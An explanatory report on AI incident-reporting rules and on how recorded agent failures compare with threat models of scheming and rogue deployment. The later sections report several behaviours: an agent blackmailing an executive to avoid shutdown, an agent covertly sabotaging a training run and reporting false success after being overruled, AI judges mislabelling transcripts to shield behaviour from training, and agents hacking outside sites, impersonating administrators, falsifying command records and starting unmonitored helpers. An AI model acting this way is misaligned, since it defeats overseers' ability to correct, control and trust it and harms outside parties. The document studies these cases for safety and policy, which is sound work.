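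Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. Under the version of the order in force since June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They report many of the less serious crashes involving driverless cars monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports, but the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles the cars drive, so researchers have to get mileage data elsewhere.

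Waymo publishes its mileage. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the result against the crash reports.

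Even when crashes are counted per mile, comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires care. A driverless car company must report many minor bumps, while NHTSA estimates that police are never told about 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes. Serious crashes allow a fairer comparison because they rarely go unreported, but there are few of them. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over Waymo's 56.7 million miles. That distance is too short to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

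The crash rate also measures the car together with the people who help it. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a request to a remote worker, who gives advice but doesn't steer. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had about 1.5 staff for each car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. A company could keep its crash rate low while its cars needed more and more help, and NHTSA's crash reports would not show the increase. The reports also leave out failures that aren't crashes, such as when a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

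### Cruise's incomplete report

Cruise also met a reporting deadline but still misled a regulator. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators, staff played a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 fine in a settlement with federal prosecutors over a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

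Officials could establish what had happened because the car had recorded it. For an AI developer, the equivalent record is the log of tool calls. A regulator that receives only the developer's summary could not detect a similar omission.

### What medical devices add

Medicine has had reporting rules for decades, but its failure rates are harder to calculate. In the US, device manufacturers must generally report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The FDA knows which devices it has authorised, but not how often doctors use each one.

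*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, about 6% of the total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical testing. The 6% figure isn't a failure rate per patient, and a device used in a thousand hospitals has many more chances to reveal a fault than one used in ten.

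Reports of harm are often too vague to show whether AI caused the harm. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them and could not tell for another 148. If a nurse reports that a scanner gave a wrong reading, the cause may be the model, the sensor or how someone positioned the patient.

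Hospitals can compare a model's predictions with what happened to their own patients to find errors that nobody reports. Wong and colleagues (2021) did this at the University of Michigan's hospital with a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its developer had reported much better accuracy.

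Many hospitals that use predictive models don't test their accuracy on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of surveyed hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. The survey dates from 2023, so these shares may have changed.

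### Who has to report, and how fast

Lawmakers have started to write similar duties for AI. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Effectively on hold until December 2027 at the earliest |
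| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | 15 days for most serious harm, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | Voluntary, but supports a legal duty in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | In force since January 2026 |
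| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House mandate | All AI companies, to the federal government | Immediately | Announced in October 2026, with no stated penalties |

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its main rules for those. Developers of general-purpose models classed under the Act as posing "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty applies whether or not they signed the code of practice, which adds specific deadlines. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

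Most of these deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred, so they would not have made Anthropic find the false murder tip any sooner. A company that monitors poorly can comply with a strict deadline because it discovers few incidents to report.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold. It covers stolen or altered models and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers. California said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from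 California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

California recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 18 November 2026). These proposals are not law.

No company or regulator appears to have published a report filed under any of these rules. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the state must begin issuing annual anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether California has received any reports. Developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

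### Washington's October mandate

Until October 2026, the federal government relied on promises from AI developers. At the end of September, OpenAI and other developers agreed to more internal oversight and independent audits under a White House framework, which Duball notes is nonbinding.

President Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its disclosure, the task force announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Aydogan reports that it called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no means of enforcement. A week later it began work with a 120-day deadline and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super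 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Although the mandate states no penalty, it may still work for a while because few AI companies want a public fight with the White House. It is also broader than SB 53, since it was a response to incidents that hurt nobody. But it doesn't define its terms, which makes it hard to comply with. A developer whose agents work around small restrictions every day needs to know which of those cases the mandate covers.

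The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. If the federal government turns the mandate into formal rules, SB 53 would allow California to accept them in place of its own, provided they are ["substantially equivalent to, or stricter than"](S18) the state's.

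### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has stronger powers than the task force because it can compel companies to hand over evidence. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

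On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and it warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

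The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising strong safeguards that a company knows are weak. But OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face as an outside organisation, not as a customer misled by a promise. The FTC may therefore learn a lot about the 2026 break-ins without being able to punish them directly.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about the safety of its products and that its poor security made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Lawsuits could make internal records public, unless the parties settle first.

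### Should the reports be public?

Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. A detailed report can show attackers how to repeat an exploit, or reveal private information about victims. It can also become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives lawyers a reason to keep it short and vague. Anthropic published its October cases voluntarily and received a White House mandate the same day and a subpoena five days later. The FTC's investigation was already under way, but other companies may still conclude that it's safer not to look closely for failures.

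American aviation has a confidential system for reporting safety problems that works well. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removed identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. The system mostly covers close calls, and a separate agency investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings.

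The argument for making reports public is that other people can use them. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. A confidential report to California's government might not have done so. Operators could use published reports to check their own agents for the same weakness, and researchers could check whether a company's account is plausible. Regulators can also miss things, especially if a report omits as much as Cruise's did.

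*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If the state keeps that evidence private, it can inform officials but few others. Anonymised summaries help only a little, because few companies build frontier models and a summary detailed enough to be useful may also identify the company.

Developers can combine confidential and public reporting. A developer could tell the regulator and any victims in confidence within days, then publish a fuller account once it has fixed the flaw. Security researchers already do something similar when they give a company time to repair its software before they publish. The developer should also publish how many sessions it searched and how it searched them, because one company might report more failures than another only because it looked harder.

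## Do the recorded failures match the threat models of autonomous agents?

Researchers developed most threat models of autonomous agents from theory and small experiments, before many people were using such agents. The failures recorded since then allow a rough test. A threat model gains support if agents have done what it predicts, though the test misses unrecorded failures.

### What each threat model predicts

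A model is scheming when it covertly pursues its own aims, perhaps through sabotage or collusion. In a rogue deployment, agents run without human knowledge or permission, whatever the motive.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives an older account of how AI systems could cause harm without hidden aims. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer, which the paper calls a negative side effect. If the robot were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might also switch off its own camera, which the paper calls reward hacking.

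In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of the more dramatic accounts. They expect AI to cause accidents and to help people who mean harm, as other technologies have, but they think familiar controls such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes can keep people in charge.

The table gives a simplified version of what each account implies on five points.

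| Threat model | Where the aim comes from | How long agents pursue it | Do agents coordinate? | Do they conceal? | Do they resist being stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The model itself | Across many tasks | Possibly, if copies share the aim | Yes, especially from overseers | Yes, covertly if open resistance would fail |
| Rogue deployment | Any source | As long as they can keep running | Usually | Yes, or people would know | Yes, if it is to last |
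| Side effects and reward hacking | The task or the reward | Until the task ends | Not predicted | Only where it helps the score | Only where stopping prevents success |
| Normal technology | The people who build, use or misuse the system | As long as people let it run | As people designed it | Rarely | Rarely, and ordinary controls should work |

### METR's 44 incidents

METR compiled its catalogue of agent incidents as evidence for a wider assessment of the risks from autonomous agents. The catalogue contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

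| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 published cases happened in real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misalignment.

It graded each case for overreach and for deception, which covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the cases within each tier.

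Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

The 25 cases don't show that 57% of overreaching agents are deceptive, because the catalogue isn't a representative sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic supplied nearly half the catalogue because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than other companies do, so its share is weak evidence that its models behave worse. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

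The finding about logs may be out of date. In the Hugging Face break-in, which isn't among the catalogue's sources, some agents experimented with falsifying the record of their commands, though only to fool an automated grader.

### Could agents have set up a rogue deployment?

The wider assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

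METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Some incidents in the catalogue were nearly as severe as the actions needed to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents seemed far from able to keep one going while a company urgently tried to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

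The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the pilot without the public learning of it, and they could redact or anonymise their private information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The published conclusion is therefore probably sound for what it covers, but readers can't tell how much worse the private details looked.

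Two later events came close to a small rogue deployment. OpenAI's agents spent days on a project that nobody had assigned them, although OpenAI had started the agents. At Anthropic, an agent on a sensitive computing cluster started helpers that nobody knew about or was monitoring. This case fits the definition of a rogue deployment quite well, though there was no sign of a plot. Neither group survived a determined effort to remove it, so METR's second conclusion still holds.

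### Counting suspected scheming on social media

For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for scheming by AI systems in everyday use. They collected more than 180,000 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They used language models to help sort the posts and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, including cases where agents lied to users or ignored direct instructions. The researchers found no catastrophic cases, but considered some of the behaviour a possible precursor to them.

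Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But coding agents became more popular and worked on longer tasks during those months, and the study had no data on how many sessions people ran. People could therefore have reported many more incidents even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed constant.

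The posts are also weak evidence of motive. A user may call a false statement a lie when the model only made a mistake. People share dramatic screenshots more readily than dull ones, and the screenshots often leave out the earlier part of the conversation and can be faked. The 698 cases suggest that behaviour resembling scheming occurs outside laboratories, but they don't show how often a model was pursuing an aim of its own.

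### What models do in simulations

In simulations, researchers can see the model's full record and change one detail at a time. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an agent that handled a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. This looks like the resistance to shutdown that scheming predicts, but the researchers had left the agent few other ways to protect itself. When Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

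Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed this with new simulations and reported that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. One new case comes closer to classic scheming. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. It had objected on grounds of AI welfare, and the project lead had overruled it. Then it did the following:

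1. It reasoned that cancelling the training run would alert the team, who would simply restart it.
2. It found that the software would load a saved file without checking where the file came from.
3. It planted a file full of zeros, so the run would finish normally but change nothing.
4. It reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully" and left out the file.
5. It admitted what it had done when the project lead asked specific questions about the run.

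Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6 covertly sabotaged it in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did, though zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. Several of those ten models openly overrode the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

These rates come from a deliberate search for bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues adjusted this scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in a scenario tailored to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model's, but it sabotaged the project at similar rates in runs with and without such a remark.

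In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and deleted a spreadsheet entry showing a suspicious $35,000 payment to him. It was obeying its user, so this is closer to ordinary misuse than to scheming. In a different run of the same scenario, it sided with the investors. It leaked the founder's files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions. This is a form of resisting being stopped, though many people would approve of the motive.

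The experiment with the most direct consequences for supervision tested AI judges, which companies use to select training data and to monitor other models. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. They varied what they told the judges about how their labels would be used.

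| Judge | Told that a "no" would train the refusal away | Told that a "yes" would be penalised instead | Told nothing about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | 86% | 17% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels | 74% | 3% | Not given here |

The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. In some runs the judge wrote that the true answer was no, then answered yes to protect the behaviour. A stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, mostly because the model declined to answer in the required form. GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels in only 11% of calls in the first condition, but all the transcripts concerned values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend.

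Outside tests, there is little evidence of models acting on such values against their users. OpenAI monitored its coding agents and found no sign of aims beyond the assigned task. The public case that most clearly resembles the blackmail scenario is from early 2026, when a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Even in that case, the agent's aim began with a task, getting its code accepted.

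### How the predictions score

The table compares failures in ordinary use with the more serious break-ins during tests in 2026. It excludes simulations because their designers chose the situation.

| Point | Ordinary use | Break-ins during tests | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the aim came from | Almost always the user's task | Passing the test, or helping other agents pass | Side effects and reward hacking |
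| How long agents pursued it | Usually one session | Hours or days, and some agents reused what others had left | Reward hacking, but for longer than most people expected |
| Coordination | Little on record | About 700 agents in one attack | Rogue deployment or collusion |
| Concealment | False reports and some hidden workarounds | Fake identities, edited posts and falsified command records | Partly scheming, though mostly aimed at graders and outsiders |
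| Resistance to being stopped | Many attempts to get around blocks, but no clear fight against a shutdown | The same | Side effects, or normal technology |

No threat model is right about all five. Reward hacking best explains motive, which matters most for predicting what an agent will do next, but the 2016 account gave no reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves. Scheming correctly predicts several of the methods, but there is no good evidence for its central claim that the AI model has a lasting aim of its own.

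### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

Anthropic has published its own estimates of this risk since 2025. In October that year, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. In April 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk very low for Mythos Preview, but higher than for previous models.

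In August, Anthropic raised the rating to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. The company raised the rating because the incidents had made it less sure of those arguments.

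Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model could do poor work on safety research, or sabotage it. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help a future misaligned model. It could escape with a copy of itself or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic, or it could undermine other AI developers or governments. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

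risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's risk ratings depend heavily on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If the claim is wrong, finding no misalignment would be weaker evidence that none exists, and monitors would prevent less of the harm. Suppose the chance of misalignment is estimated at 1% and safeguards are expected to miss 20% of the harm. If the true figures are 5% and 80%, the risk is 20 times as high as estimated. These figures are invented, and Anthropic gives its ratings in words.

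thezvi agreed with a rating of low but found several of the arguments weak, and pointed out a problem with the old rating. Anthropic rates the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model as low. The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so on Anthropic's own figures it could not have been very low.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor edits after Anthropic's comments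 and changed none of its conclusions.

This makes METR's agreement useful mainly as a check on Anthropic's reasoning. A reviewer who reads only the report can find gaps in its arguments but not incidents it leaves out. Anthropic also had a Mythos 5 model review the assessment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. It had more evidence than METR, but Mythos 5 was one of the two main models under assessment.

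The August report covered events up to 15 July, and Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test. After examining them, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had taken unapproved actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). At that rate, the behaviour is hard to dismiss as a freak event, although the test ran without safeguards that protect the public version.

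### Were these ordinary engineering faults?

Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the word "rogue" is a misleading comparison with people that makes for good headlines. Anthropic once went further in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. According to Mowshowitz, a critic's list of the company's mistakes includes this letter, which called Anthropic's break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

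Engineering faults, such as open internet connections and overly broad credentials, explain much of what went wrong. Fixing these faults would have prevented most of the damage, whatever the models were like, which supports the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

But an open connection only gives an agent an opportunity. The UK testers had opened theirs on purpose, and in most runs the agent took no unapproved action. Models also behave very differently in the same environment. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than Sonnet 5. Both had the same fault in their environment, so the difference must come from the models, including how capable they are. A badly configured network also doesn't explain why an agent would invent several people to win a maintainer's trust.

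The two explanations are therefore compatible, because a failure can require both a model that takes a harmful action and a missing safeguard that would have stopped it. Companies can add safeguards sooner than they can retrain the models, but they will miss some gaps, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

### Does it matter whose aim it was?

Anthropic's threat model covers harm that follows from misaligned reasoning, and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. thezvi objects that this draws attention away from the harm agents do while pursuing some other goal. At OpenAI, agents trying to pass a test also corrupted part of the company's training process, and so arguably its safety research. That result is close to one of Anthropic's eight routes to harm, though it didn't require any agent to intend it.

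For Hugging Face, it made little difference whether the agents wanted power or a better score. A task can also give an agent a reason to do almost anything it would do with a hostile aim. An agent that can't finish its task without more access has a reason to seek that access and to evade any monitor that stands in the way. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a thezvi blog post interpreting METR's investigation, describes signs of this. According to the post, the agents had a clear secondary motive to gain knowledge and abilities that would be generally useful to them.

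Still, where an agent's aim comes from affects how easily people can prevent the next incident. An agent that harms others to complete a task can be given a different task, a clear limit or permission to give up. In Anthropic's reruns, a well-timed reminder of which systems were allowed usually stopped Mythos 5. A schemer would probably obey such a reminder while someone was watching and wait for a better chance. It would also have a reason to behave well in the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe.

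Task-driven harm and scheming can do the same damage in a single incident, but preventing further incidents requires different measures. A risk report that leaves out task-driven harm will be too optimistic, because that is the kind agents have actually caused. A report that treats the two as equivalent may recommend clearer instructions for scheming, which instructions can't solve.

### What the coordination at OpenAI changed

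Before 2026, most evidence that agents might organise themselves came from experiments designed to study this behaviour. OpenAI's agents divided up work and set their own rules, though OpenAI was not testing for this. The agents had separate tasks, and none had been put in charge of the others. Mowshowitz reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

In an earlier incident in May, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody quotes an account in which some of them impersonated the site's administrator, using a username that replaced one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before the public did.

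These cases are strong evidence that agents can coordinate without anyone designing them to, and that coordinating can make them more capable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that nobody has good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing and why. The 2016 account and the normal-technology view both need revising on this point.

They are weaker evidence of collusion against human overseers. Nearly all the agents were copies of one research model, stuck on the same kind of impossible task. Copies facing the same obstacle will often reach the same idea without any loyalty to one another. Most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the board. The ones that found it wrote their plans in plain language, where a person could have read them.

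More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it. They may have persuaded one another, which would mean that one bad idea can spread through a whole group. Or each may have decided alone, in which case having copies check one another would add little protection.

### What can a silent monitor prove?

Companies often point out that their monitors have found no coherent scheming. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the monitors were to catch it. If *p* is the chance that a model is scheming before anyone looks, and *d* is the chance that monitoring would have revealed the scheming by now, then the chance that the model is scheming even though monitoring found nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The table uses an invented value of 10% for *p* and assumes that monitors never flag an honest model as scheming.

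| Chance that monitoring would have revealed scheming | Chance of scheming after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The lack of recorded cases is good evidence against clumsy scheming, for which *d* is high, but poor evidence against scheming that a model hides well. Nobody can measure *d* directly in that case because there are no confirmed examples. Developers test their monitors on staged misbehaviour and on real misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Watching for longer doesn't help much if the monitor would miss the same thing every time.

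Defenders of the current ratings reply that this reasoning could justify any level of suspicion, because if finding no misbehavior never counts as evidence, no result could show that a model is safe. Anthropic therefore argues that a complex plot should leave traces, since its models do badly at complicated tasks when they can't write down their reasoning. thezvi thinks this is probably true for now and will become less true as models improve. But the evidence comes mainly from tests, and a model able to hide its abilities could hide them in those tests. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the report's limitations.

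In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, doubts that anyone can yet quantify the risk with confidence. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it's hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to pass the test.

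In the experiment with AI judges, some Claude judges recognised the behaviour they were supposed to report but mislabelled it to stop developers from training it away. The formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a monitor either detects scheming or fails to. The judges were protecting refusals that many people would admire, and no one has shown that a monitor would do the same for sabotage. But when one model reports that another has done nothing wrong, the report depends on the first model's values as well as its ability to detect wrongdoing.
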